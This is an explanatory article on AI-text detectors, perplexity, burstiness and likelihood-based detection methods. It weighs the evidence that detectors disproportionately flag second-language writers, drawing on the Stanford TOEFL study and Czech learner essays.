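# Why machine-text signals overlap with second-language and simplified writing

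## Learner writing, simplified writing and how machine text is detected

AI-text detectors are programs that estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. A language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, has learned from a very large body of writing to predict what comes next in a text. In a survey from early 2024, about two-thirds of teachers said they used a detector regularly (Davalos and Yin, 2024, *AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating*). Editors now run submissions through detectors too (Johnston, 2026, *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*). Detectors sometimes flag work that a person wrote, and a long-standing complaint is that this happens most to people writing in a second language.

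Ken Sahib, a multilingual student who had spent most of his childhood in Italy, received a zero on a reading summary for an introductory networking course at Berkeley College in New York. When he asked about the mark, his teacher replied by email, "Every tool I tried produced the same result". Sahib eventually passed the course, but he told Davalos and Yin that he and the teacher barely spoke afterwards. Davalos and Yin rely on his statements and the emails, so their account does not independently prove who wrote the summary. The flag may have come from his writing in a second language or from the task itself, because summarising a technical text gives any student little freedom in choosing words.

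People learning English, officials writing public leaflets and language models answering requests produce sentences in very different ways. Why might their texts look alike to a detector that measures only wording, and how similar are they really?

### Second-language writers and simplified registers

Second-language writers, who are writing in a language they learned after their first, range enormously in ability. The usual scale is the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR), which the Council of Europe published in 2001. It has six levels: A1 and A2 for basic users, B1 and B2 for independent users, and C1 and C2 for proficient users. Each level describes what a person can do with the language. Someone at A1 can write a short postcard or fill in a form with personal details. Someone at B1 can write simple connected text on familiar topics, and someone at B2 can write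 an essay or report that argues for a point of view. A C1 writer can handle complex subjects in well-organised prose, with good control of connecting words. A C2 writer does so with more ease and precision, although the framework does not equate C2 with being a native speaker. Universities that teach in English commonly require around B2 or C1.

A learner here means a person still studying the language. Learners write with the words and constructions they have so far, and may reuse a safe phrase because they do not know another. Many second-language writers are long past that stage. In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, the Kenyan blogger marcusolang describes spending days on a proposal and getting the reply that it "sounds a little like it was written by ChatGPT". That judgement came from a human reader, not a detector. The blogger traces the style to years of formal English schooling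 that rewarded a wide vocabulary, so a shortage of words probably did not make the proposal sound mechanical. A finding about B1 exam candidates may therefore tell us little about a C2 professional, even though many studies count both as "non-native".

A register is a way of using language tied to a situation or purpose, such as news reports, exam essays or assembly instructions, and one person may write in several. A simplified register deliberately restricts words and grammar so that more readers can follow. Graded storybooks for language students keep to a limited word list. Simplified Technical English, which the aerospace industry uses for maintenance manuals, generally allows an approved word only one meaning. Plain language follows published guidelines and serves the general public. An engineer writing a maintenance manual chooses to leave out many familiar words, whereas a learner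 may never have learned them, but the resulting texts can be hard to tell apart.

### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one word piece at a time. Word pieces, or tokens, are short words and fragments of longer ones, and a model has a fixed stock of many thousands. Suppose the text so far is "The meeting will take". The model computes a probability for every piece in its stock: perhaps 0.9 for "place", 0.02 for "about" and almost nothing for the rest (the figures are invented). The software then draws one piece according to those probabilities, often with a setting that favours the likelier ones, adds it to the text, and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next position. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

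P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where each w is a word piece and the bar means "given what came before". Nothing in this product requires that the model wrote the text. Given a student's essay, the model can compute the probability of each of the student's words in the same way, and much of machine-text detection depends on that.

A model trained only to predict text continues documents. Given a question, it may well produce a list of further questions, since such lists occur in its training data. Developers train an instruction-tuned model further to follow requests and give answers that people prefer. They typically train it first on examples of requests with good answers, then collect judgements about which of two answers is better and adjust the model towards the preferred kind. This second stage affects style because it reinforces whatever manner the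 judges liked, and the model may then write that way even when nobody asked for it.

In *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, a review of the field, Mikros (2025) writes that models in their default mode tend towards statistically "average" patterns and more standardised grammar than human texts. But Mikros also stresses that a prompt or a writing sample can push a model into many registers and voices, so there is no single machine style for a detector to find.

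### Two families of detector

Likelihood-based detectors score a text from the probabilities that a language model gives to its words. This reference model need not be the one suspected of writing the text. GLTR, an early tool, shows how high each word ranks in the reference model's predictions; a long run of top-ranked words suggests machine writing. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) explains that DetectGPT makes many slightly altered versions of a passage and tests whether the original is more probable than they are. Model-generated text tends to sit near a local peak of probability, so small changes make it less probable. Human text should show this less, because its writer was not choosing words by the model's probabilities.

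These methods do not need labelled essays, but they do need word probabilities, which the companies behind many leading models do not provide. A detector must then use another model as a stand-in, which weakens the signal, as *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) points out. In *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) found such detectors highly sensitive to the choice of stand-in, so an essay's score depends on that model as well as on the essay.

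Developers train a classifier on texts they know to be human-written or machine-written, so that it learns to separate the two groups. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, distinguishes two approaches. In the first, researchers choose measurable features, such as grammatical habits, and the program learns how to weigh them. In the second, they further train an existing language model on the raw essays, and it learns its own cues. The second approach tends to be slightly more accurate on familiar material, but it is much harder to inspect, and its accuracy can drop sharply on essays written to new prompts or by new models.

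The families overlap in practice. In an experiment in Hao's chapter, for example, a trained classifier used likelihood scores as its input. Hao works at ETS, which runs the GRE graduate admissions test and the TOEFL test of English. The experiment used 200 human essays on two public GRE prompts and 400 essays from each of seven GPT models. The software used the much older GPT-2 to compute each essay's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The classifier then received a set of these perplexity values for each essay and its sentences.

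Each classifier did well on essays from the model it was trained on. The classifiers for GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini also did well on essays from the other four models in that group, but classifiers trained on other models generally did poorly on essays from o4-mini and GPT-5. Training on essays from all seven models largely fixed this. Since every classifier used the same perplexity features, the failures suggest that the newer models' essays had a different perplexity profile from the older ones', so the rule that low perplexity means machine text is too simple even for one company's models.

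### From a score to a verdict

Either kind of detector produces a number, and a number accuses nobody. Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector calls a text machine-written. (Where low values are the suspicious ones, as with perplexity, the scale runs the other way, but the principle is the same.)

Suppose a detector checks 250 essays, 200 written by students and 50 by a model. At a certain threshold, it flags 4 of the student essays and 40 of the model's. Its false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that it flags, is 4 out of 200, or 2%. Its detection rate, the share of machine-written texts that it flags, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. A stricter threshold might flag only one student essay but miss ten more machine-written ones. The chance that a flagged essay is human-written is a separate figure, which also depends on the mix of essays. In this batch,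 4 of the 44 flagged essays are human-written, or about one in eleven. If the batch had 200 human-written essays but only 5 machine-written ones, the same detector at the same threshold would flag about 4 of each, so about half of the flagged essays would be human-written.

A strict threshold reduces detection much more in some cases than in others. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) reports one case in which SurpMark, the detector it proposes, caught 41% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1% and 90% at a rate of 5%. The texts came from GPT-Neo, a small and old model. On news text from GPT-5-Chat, Fast-DetectGPT, a likelihood-based detector, caught only 2% and 4% at the same false positive rates. Flagging texts at random would catch 5% at the looser setting, so the detector had no useful signal here and no choice of threshold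 could have made it effective.

Thresholds also help explain why published error rates differ so widely. Davalos and Yin ran two commercial services, GPTZero and Copyleaks, on 500 college application essays from the summer of 2022. People almost certainly wrote these essays, since ChatGPT did not yet exist, but each service flagged 1% to 2% of them (five to ten essays), some with near-total confidence. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) summarises an audit by Jabarian and Imas that tested four detectors on 1,992 everyday excerpts. Openly available systems misclassified up to 78% of the human text as machine text. With false positives capped at 0.5%, only one commercial system still detected much machine text. These overall rates pool all writers, so they don't show whether second-language writers fare worse than others.

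### Shared features, detector behaviour and false accusations

Aformeziem (2026) makes the usual argument about second-language writers in *Catching the wrong students*, a post about British universities. According to the post, these students tend to use shorter sentences, fewer different words and less idiomatic phrasing, and detection algorithms associate these patterns with machines. The post says this explains why seven detectors misclassified over 61% of essays by non-native writers in a 2023 Stanford study. This may be right, but the first claim is about texts, the second about software and the third about the cause of an error, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the next.

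Researchers can check without a detector whether second-language, simplified and machine writing share a feature. They need to measure it in all three and in comparable writing by first-language authors, ideally on similar topics and at similar lengths. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) reports that essays by non-native writers of Czech were on average less predictable to a language model than essays by native writers, the reverse of the Stanford result for English. Writing in a second language therefore does not always make wording more predictable.

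Even when machine text shares a feature with learner or simplified writing, a detector may ignore it. This is hard to check in commercial products, which typically return a label and a probability without reasons, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes. Likelihood-based detectors are designed to measure predictability. Trained classifiers could have learned other features, but *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) concludes that they largely pick up how typical a text is, much as likelihood-based methods do. If so, switching from one type of detector to the other would not remove a bias that comes from typicality. The most direct test is to change a text's predictability while keeping its author and content fixed, and see whether the score changes.

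The claim that this use of the feature causes false accusations needs the most evidence. Researchers need texts of known authorship, a higher false positive rate for second-language writers than for comparable first-language writers, and some reason to attribute the gap to the shared feature. Test prompts, essay length or the makeup of the training data could also produce such a gap. Researchers also dispute whether the gap exists. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites work by Stowe and colleagues (2026) in which sixteen systems more often labelled essays by learners of English as machine-written. In reply to the Stanford study, Hao cites two 2024 papers by Jiang, Hao and colleagues, which used a larger dataset and found that carefully built detectors need not be biased in this way.

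People who act on a detector's flag can also make mistakes. *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), from the OIA, the student ombudsman for England and Wales, includes a case in which Turnitin's software flagged an international student's assignment. The student told the university they had used Google to find synonyms because English was not their first language, and the university treated this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase. The OIA faulted the university for this and for never considering whether the detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. Aformeziem opens with this case but leaves out that the OIA also found it reasonable to conclude that the student had colluded with another person. The OIA sent the AI charge back for a fresh decision without ruling on whether the student had used AI.

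## Perplexity: how it is computed and what raises or lowers it

Most of the argument about detectors and second-language writers depends on perplexity. Perplexity is computed from surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reference model assigns to a token in its context.

surprisal(wᵢ) = −log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A token with a probability of 0.5 carries 1 bit of surprisal, one with 0.25 carries 2 bits, and one with 0.01 carries about 6.6. To get the perplexity of a text of N tokens, a program averages the surprisals and then undoes the logarithm:

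perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

The sum runs over all N tokens. The formula uses exp when the logarithms are natural; if they are base 2, the program raises 2 to the average instead and gets the same perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among eight equally likely tokens at every step. Many papers skip the exponentiation and report the average itself, which ranks texts in the same order, as log-perplexity, cross-entropy or entropy.

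### A worked example

In this invented example, a sentence begins "My brother is", and a reference model gives the next four tokens, "a very good student", probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their surprisals are 1, 2, 1 and 2 bits, which average 1.5 bits, so the perplexity is 2 to the power of 1.5, or about 2.8.

| Last word | Token probabilities | Average surprisal (bits) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
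| student | 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| sculptor | 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 0.01 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| studnet | 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 0.001, 0.05 | 3.7 | 12.6 |

"Sculptor" is correct English, but it more than doubles the perplexity because it is rarer than "student" and less likely in that position. "Studnet" is not in the model's vocabulary, so the software splits it into "stud" and "net", both of which are improbable there. One misspelling matters far less over a whole essay. In a 300-token text with the same average of 1.5 bits per token, one like this raises the perplexity from 2.8 to 2.9, and ten raise it to 3.6.

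### Two opposite effects in learner writing

A learner with a small vocabulary will probably write "student" or some other common noun, which keeps perplexity low. The same learner may misspell the word, choose a wrong ending or combine two words that rarely occur together, and each of these errors raises perplexity. Which effect is larger depends on the writer and the language.

*Different Time, Different Language* traces the second effect token by token in essays by learners of Czech. When a correctly spelled word takes up several tokens, the first is often hard to predict but the rest are easy. In a misspelled word, the later tokens are also hard to predict. The effect of errors outweighed that of limited vocabulary in these essays, probably because Czech has many word endings that learners can get wrong. Average surprisal was 3.48 for students with at least two years of Czech and 2.97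 for proficient writers, although the proficient group supplied only 29 essays.

*Learning to Write Rationally* (Tang and van Hell, 2024) reports the opposite trend in English. The researchers measured surprisal with GPT-2 in 11,000 TOEFL essays by writers with eleven first languages, grouped into three bands by exam score. Surprisal rose from the lowest band to the highest. It also varied with the writers' first language, even after the researchers controlled for proficiency. The reported gap between the lowest band and a separate set of essays by native speakers is almost four bits per token, which would mean an almost sixteenfold difference in perplexity. That is hard to believe, so the direction of the trend deserves more weight than its size.

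Other work agrees with the Czech results. *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (2025) cites a study by Cong in which surprisal fell as second-language proficiency rose. Cong used BERT, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, so the figures are not directly comparable with GPT-2's. Still, both trends could be real. A writer who makes many mistakes lowers the perplexity of their text by learning to avoid them, while a writer who makes few mistakes but keeps to safe words raises it by learning more words. If so, the perplexity of the same person's writing may fall at one stage of learning and rise at another.

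### Grammar, readability and quality

Cong describes surprisal as a measure of "naturalness" that covers both grammar and plausibility of meaning. Grammar affects perplexity, as the misspellings show, but a correct sentence about an odd subject can still have a high perplexity, and a dull or false one can have a low perplexity. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of continuing "1, 2, 3," with "4, 5, 6", which is very easy to predict but isn't good writing.

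Perplexity is also distinct from readability. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 documents by non-native writers of English, mostly academic, with versions corrected by professional editors. In a sample of 6,000 pairs, the average Flesch–Kincaid grade, a readability score based on word and sentence length, barely changed, from 14.51 to 14.42. Yet among documents from before ChatGPT, the share that Fast-DetectGPT flagged rose from 25.2% to 31.6% after editing. A likely reason is that editors replace odd wording with more usual wording, which lowers surprisal without making sentences much shorter.

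### Why model output scores low

The first reason machine text tends to have low perplexity is training. Learning to predict the next token amounts to reducing log-perplexity on the training texts. The model generates new text from the same probabilities, so likely tokens appear often. Human authors choose words for what they want to convey, and sometimes use a token that the model ranks low. In *Fast-DetectGPT*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) explain the difference by noting that a model reproduces the combined habits of many writers, which no individual writer shares in full.

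The software that draws the tokens narrows the choice further. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), the most likely tokens after "President" are "Joe" at 0.37, "Biden" at 0.24 and "Donald" at 0.11. Under a setting called top-p, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches p, then discards the others and rescales the rest. If p were 0.7, it would keep only these three, and their probabilities would rise to about 0.51, 0.33 and 0.15. The other tokens, which had a combined probability of 0.28, could no longer appear. Typical values of p, around 0.9 or 0.95, cut off less. A similar setting, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens, such as the 40 most likely. A low "temperature" shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones without removing any.

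Preference training adds to this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "typicality bias" in human judges, who tend to prefer familiar-sounding answers and so push the model towards typical text. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) credits this finding to Zhang and colleagues.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how much narrower the choice becomes. Their measure starts from entropy, the average surprisal to expect at a position if the next token comes from the model's own probabilities:

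H = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

where the sum runs over every token w that could come next. They average the entropy over a text and take the exponential. The result, which they call the branching factor, is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. They compared base models, trained only to predict text, with instruction-tuned versions from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Tuning reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, and in some cases from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. With 1.2 plausible continuations, the opening words are close to fixed. The branching factor usually fell further as the text went on, in base models too.

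Giving a base model a short opening in the style of a tuned model produced a similar drop. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that tuning mostly steers the model onto predictable paths it had already learned.

Researchers disagree about which stage of training narrows a model's output. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu in which training on example answers preserved variety and preference training destroyed it. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that the stage depends on the training data. They used Olmo 3, an open model family with a copy released after every stage. They had each copy answer every prompt 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. In one line of models, training on examples from only two other models removed 62% of the base model's variety. In another line,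 whose examples came from more mixed sources, this stage removed 38% and preference training removed another 23 percentage points. Models that skipped both stages and learned only from rewards kept 93%.

The Olmo results complicate this account of perplexity. The variety of wording in the answers mostly held steady or rose after tuning, so the tuned models were giving much the same answer in different words. However, all the models ran at a temperature of 0.6, below the 1.0 recommended for the base model, which may have made the base model's wording unusually repetitive. The branching factor is closer to what a detector measures because it concerns the choice of the next token.

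*Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) presents DivEye, a detector that uses the way surprisal varies across a text. In a test on 600 texts from eight versions of Olmo 3, DivEye was 97.33% accurate on the base model and made no errors on versions with preference training. The difference is small because DivEye already did so well on the base model, but its direction is consistent with the narrowing.

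### Topic, genre, length and the reference model

A detector normally receives an answer without its prompt. Hans and colleagues call this "the capybara problem". They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are easy to predict from the request but very improbable together without it. The reference model gave the passage a higher perplexity than the average for human writing, so a detector using raw perplexity would have classified it as human-written.

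Genre can affect surprisal almost as much as authorship does. *Different Time, Different Language* reports an average surprisal for human-written Czech of 3.30 in a broad corpus made up mainly of news and magazines, 2.82 in online news, 2.40 on Wikipedia and 2.34 in thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT. Machine-written text in the style of the broad corpus averaged 2.14. The human abstracts were much closer to that figure than to the 3.30 for human texts in the corpus, so a threshold that works for magazine articles could flag a large share of human-written abstracts, whatever the writers' first language.

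Short texts tend to have higher perplexity because the first tokens, which have little context to help predict them, make up more of the average. To reduce this effect, the Czech study left the first 50 tokens out of its averages. Averages are also noisier for short texts, where one unusual name can change the result considerably. Bao and colleagues found that Fast-DetectGPT became steadily more accurate as passages got longer. In *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) report that, in theory, if the statistical distance between human and machine writing halves, a detector needs about four times as many independent samples to tell them apart equally well. A single paragraph is therefore a poor basis for judging whether a student used a machine to write it.

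Texts that the reference model has often met in training also score low. Famous passages appear many times on the web, and a model may have more or less memorised them. A student who quotes such a passage at length, or reproduces standard legal wording, adds very predictable stretches to an essay. (Stock phrases are a milder case.)

Finally, perplexity depends on the reference model. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019) points out that a high surprisal may reflect a model's failure to predict an ordinary word. GPT-2 handles Czech badly, for instance, so the Czech study scored its texts with a small Llama model. With that model, text generated by another Llama model was slightly more predictable than text from GPT-4o, probably because the generator and the reference model belonged to the same family. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) similarly suggests that machine text in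 general has low perplexity because the paper's reference models, from the old GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families, share training material with the newer models that generate the text.

A text that a model predicts well may still be hard for a person to predict. Psychologists of language use surprisal to explain reading times, since people take longer to read less expected words. Better language models give better estimates of those times, but only up to around 2 billion tokens of training, according to work cited in *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024). Beyond that point, models predict rare constructions too well to resemble human readers.

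### Burstiness

Perplexity is an average, so two texts can have the same perplexity even if predictability varies much more within one of them. In machine-text detection, "burstiness" means the amount of this variation, usually from sentence to sentence. (In other branches of linguistics, it means the tendency of a term to recur in clusters.) An essay whose sentences range in perplexity from 8 to 60 has higher burstiness than one whose sentences all stay near 20. The assumption is that people mix plain and unexpected sentences more than models do.

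Burstiness has no single agreed formula. One simple version is the variance of the surprisals, the average squared distance from their mean. In the worked example, changing a single word raises the variance from 0.25 for "a very good student" to about 5.5 for "a very good sculptor". Tang and van Hell calculated this variance for their TOEFL essays and found no significant difference between the three proficiency bands, although weaker writers' essays were more predictable on average. If that holds more widely, relying on burstiness instead of perplexity would make a detector less likely to treat beginners and advanced writers differently.

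### Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars

Newer likelihood-based detectors try to correct for context. They compare how predictable the actual words are with how predictable likely words would be in the same positions.

Fast-DetectGPT starts by running the passage through a model once, which gives a set of probabilities for every position. At each position it draws alternative tokens from those probabilities, 10,000 by default, while the preceding words stay as the author wrote them. It then works out the log-probability of the real passage and of the alternatives, and combines them in a score:

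score = (log-probability of the passage − mean for the alternatives) / standard deviation for the alternatives

Bao and colleagues found that machine passages score around 3 and human passages around 0. Their method does not need to draw alternatives, because a formula gives the mean and standard deviation exactly. It ran about 340 times faster than DetectGPT, which needs about a hundred altered versions of each passage.

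If one model does both the drawing and the scoring, the numerator is the total entropy minus the total surprisal. Suppose the model gives four possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, so the entropy is 1.75 bits. Picking the first token gives a surprisal of 1 bit, which is 0.75 below the entropy and counts towards a machine verdict. Picking the last gives 3 bits, which is 1.25 above the entropy and counts against it. After "The meeting will take", the word "place" might have a probability of 0.9, and picking it counts for much less because hardly anything else was likely.

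In Bao and colleagues' tests on news, stories and biomedical answers, this comparison helped more with GPT-4 than with the weaker ChatGPT. Given a random ChatGPT text and a random human one, raw likelihood ranked the ChatGPT text as more machine-like 94% of the time, and Fast-DetectGPT did so 96% of the time. With GPT-4 texts, raw likelihood did so 82% of the time and Fast-DetectGPT 91%. Both generators are from 2023, and Fast-DetectGPT has since done very badly on news text from GPT-5-Chat.

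Binoculars makes a similar comparison but divides where Fast-DetectGPT subtracts, as *Decoupling Content and Expression* (2025) notes. It uses two closely related models, Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, and first computes the text's log-perplexity under one of them. Then, at each position, it averages the surprisals that one model gives to every possible next token, weighted by the probabilities that the other model gives to those tokens. The average over all positions, called the log cross-perplexity, estimates how surprising a machine's choices would have been in this context. The score is the log-perplexity divided by the log cross-perplexity, and Binoculars classifies text that scores below about 0.9 as machine-written.

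Two examples with invented figures show how the score works. A student's plain summary has a log-perplexity of 1.8, and its cross-perplexity is also 1.8 because the subject leaves little choice of words. Dividing the first by the second gives a score of 1, which is typical of human writing. A model's capybara story has a log-perplexity of 2.4 and a cross-perplexity of 3.2, so it scores 0.75 and the detector flags it. Raw perplexity would have ranked the student's summary as more machine-like than the story. The real capybara passage scored 0.73 on Binoculars. But Binoculars cannot correct for everything. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and three of the eleven famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried scored in the machine range.

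The correction should therefore help people whose task makes their wording predictable, such as a student summarising a networking chapter. It may not help a learner who has a real choice of words and keeps choosing the most common one, because the score counts that pattern as machine-like. Tang and van Hell's results give some reason for concern. Essays in their lowest band combined the lowest surprisal with the highest entropy, meaning the writers used likely words even though the model's predictions were less certain. Both subtraction and division would make such essays score as more machine-like. But Tang and van Hell did not run a detector on the essays, and the effects they report are implausibly large, so their results are a weak basis for a prediction.

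Tests of Binoculars are more encouraging. Hans and colleagues ran it on essays from a website where learners of English ask for help with academic writing, and it classified 99.67% of them correctly, before and after grammar correction. Park and colleagues ran 13 detectors, at their published settings, on the documents from before ChatGPT. Four that use raw token statistics, such as likelihood and rank, flagged at least 99.8% of the unedited versions, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25.2%, and Binoculars flagged almost none. The comparison has no papers by native speakers, so the near-total flagging may come from thresholds that do not suit academic prose, whoever writes it. It also has no machine-written papers, so it does not rule out that Binoculars avoided false positives by flagging very little of any text.

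## Whether low perplexity explains the flagging of second-language writers

The usual explanation for why detectors flag second-language writers has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Second-language writers produce text with lower perplexity than comparable first-language writers do.
2. Detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of machine writing.
3. Therefore detectors flag second-language writers more often.

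Both premises are empirical, and either could hold for some languages or detectors but not others. There is some reason to doubt that second-language writing has low perplexity, since a learner's errors raise perplexity while a small vocabulary lowers it. Even if both premises hold, a detector might flag these writers mainly for some other reason, in which case a detector that ignored perplexity could be just as unfair.

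### The Stanford study of 2023

Most versions of this argument go back to a single Stanford study. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven off-the-shelf detectors on 91 TOEFL essays and 88 essays by US eighth-graders (usually aged 13 or 14). The detectors included GPTZero, Originality.AI and OpenAI's classifier for GPT-2 text. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum and were written in 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. The eighth-grade essays came from a public dataset for research on automated essay scoring.

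The seven detectors flagged an average of 61.22% of the 91 TOEFL essays (about 56), but only 5.19% of the 88 eighth-grade essays (four to five). Of the TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89, or nearly 98%, by at least one. Mikros mistakenly attributes the 98% figure to a single detector.

If the seven detectors had made their mistakes independently, they would have agreed on about three TOEFL essays at most. They agreed on 18, which suggests that they were responding to something in common, and Liang and colleagues propose low perplexity. But the detectors may also have shared software, in which case they amount to fewer than seven separate tests. According to the study, most of them ran on GPT-2, and *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* mentions a free online detector whose scores matched those of OpenAI's classifier to two decimal places.

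To check their explanation, the researchers measured perplexity with GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the other 73. (The methods section describes a paired test, which suits an essay before and after rewriting but not two groups of different sizes, so the exact significance is uncertain.) This result supports the premise that detectors tend to flag low-perplexity text, but because all 91 essays are by second-language writers, it doesn't show that their writing is more predictable than anyone else's.

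The researchers then asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. Perplexity rose, the average false positive rate fell from 61.22% to 11.77%, and the number of unanimously flagged essays fell from 18 to one. They also asked ChatGPT to simplify the eighth-grade essays so they read as if a non-native speaker had written them. Perplexity fell, and the average false positive rate rose from 5.19% to 56.65%.

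This is the best evidence in the study, but the two halves of the experiment are not equally strong. Once ChatGPT had rewritten the essays, they were no longer purely human. A flag on a simplified eighth-grade essay was therefore partly correct, and some of the rise may come from detectors recognising ChatGPT's wording. The enriched TOEFL essays don't have this problem. ChatGPT's involvement should have made them look more machine-written, yet the detectors flagged them far less. Word choice clearly mattered to these detectors. Whether it mattered through perplexity is less certain, because ChatGPT may have changed other things at the same time, such as grammar or stock exam phrases. (In a separate test, Liang and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to rewrite its own text in a more elevated style hid much of it from the detectors.)

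The comparison also has weaknesses, because TOEFL candidates and American eighth-graders differ in age and schooling as well as first language, and they answered different questions. The first version of the preprint by Liang and colleagues compared the TOEFL essays with 70 US college application essays instead, mostly from a website's collection of successful examples. The detectors classified those almost perfectly as well, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of eighth-graders. But a personal story for an admissions office is even less like a TOEFL essay. The fairest comparison would be with first-language writers answering the same TOEFL questions in the same time.

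It is also unclear how the TOEFL essays were written. They came from a forum, so candidates may not have written them under exam conditions, and some may have memorised or adapted a model answer. Liang and colleagues describe the samples as small and the study as a pilot.

In their remaining test, which did not involve exams, they measured the perplexity of abstracts from 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell before the release of ChatGPT. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity (p = 0.035), and the difference remained when the researchers controlled for reviewers' ratings. This is weak support because the test was one-sided, so it looked only for a difference in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07. An author's country is also a poor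 guide to first language, since so many people in the field work abroad.

### Whether second-language writing is more predictable

*Different Time, Different Language* provides a direct test of the premise about writers by comparing the two groups' essays with the same small Llama model that its researchers used for Czech. The Stanford TOEFL essays had an average surprisal of 2.5, and the eighth-grade essays 2.99. If the logarithms are natural, as they usually are in such software, these figures correspond to perplexities of about 12 and 20. The two groups overlap, but judging from the spread within each, a random TOEFL essay would be more predictable than a random eighth-grade essay about four times out of five.

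The second-language candidates' essays do have lower perplexity than the eighth-graders' essays, but the candidates' limited vocabulary, which is the usual explanation, may not account for the whole gap. Eighth-graders misspell words and lose control of long sentences, and these errors raise the perplexity of their essays.

In Czech, the same model gave the opposite result. The 450 essays by learners averaged 3.48 (a perplexity of roughly 32), and 450 essays of similar length by native speakers at primary and secondary school averaged 3.19 (roughly 24). With this many essays, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The ages differ here too, but comparing learners with schoolchildren should, if anything, have made the learners look more predictable.

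The 29 essays by proficient second-language writers averaged 2.97, against 2.85 for 29 by native speakers aged 16 to 18, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The proficient group matters because learners' errors reveal little about how advanced writers write. But 24 of the 29 proficient writers were native speakers of another Slavic language, which made Czech grammar easier for them to learn. The result may not apply to proficient writers whose first language is Chinese or Arabic.

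Czech word endings may not be the only reason the two languages differ. The TOEFL candidates may also have known English better than the Czech learners knew Czech. Nobody has yet separated these explanations by comparing learners of both languages at the same level.

Another way to test the premise is to make second-language writing more native-like and see whether its perplexity rises or falls. Native-speaking editors at Wordvice, an editing company, edited the manuscripts that Park and colleagues studied. One of the study's 13 detectors rescales average surprisal so that a higher score means lower perplexity. That score rose slightly after editing, and it rose most in the documents that editors had changed most.

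ChatGPT's rewriting of the TOEFL essays raised perplexity, while the editors' work lowered it, although both were meant to make the writing sound more native. This is probably because ChatGPT was told to enhance the vocabulary, while the editors also corrected grammar and odd wording. For writers like Wordvice's customers, then, departures from standard English seem to add more surprisal than richer wording would. This is only indirect evidence against the premise, because an edited manuscript is still not the paper a native speaker would have written.

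### Whether detectors respond to low perplexity

*AI detectors biased against non-native English writers*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, quotes the study's senior author, James Zou, as saying that detectors "typically score based on a metric known as 'perplexity'". This is true of tools that score raw likelihood and of the classifiers in Hao's experiment, which received only perplexity values. But at least one of the seven detectors in the Stanford study, OpenAI's GPT-2 classifier, learned from labelled texts and does not calculate perplexity. Even the most accurate of the seven flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays, so OpenAI's classifier must have flagged at least that many. Either it had learned something that tends to accompany low perplexity, or it was responding to a different feature of the essays.

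*Different Time, Different Language* tests the premise on three detectors for Czech. The first is a simple classifier based on which words a text contains, regardless of their order. The second is RobeCzech, a Czech language model, further trained on labelled texts. Both were trained on the same material, mostly news and magazine writing and GPT-4o's imitations of it. The third is Plagramme, a commercial service whose workings are not public. The table gives the share of human-written essays that each detector flagged.

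| Detector | Learners | Native pupils | Proficient second-language writers | Native writers aged 16–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier | 8.7% | 6.2% | 24.1% | 24.1% |
| RobeCzech, first version | 47.6% | 28.4% | 89.7% | 62.1% |
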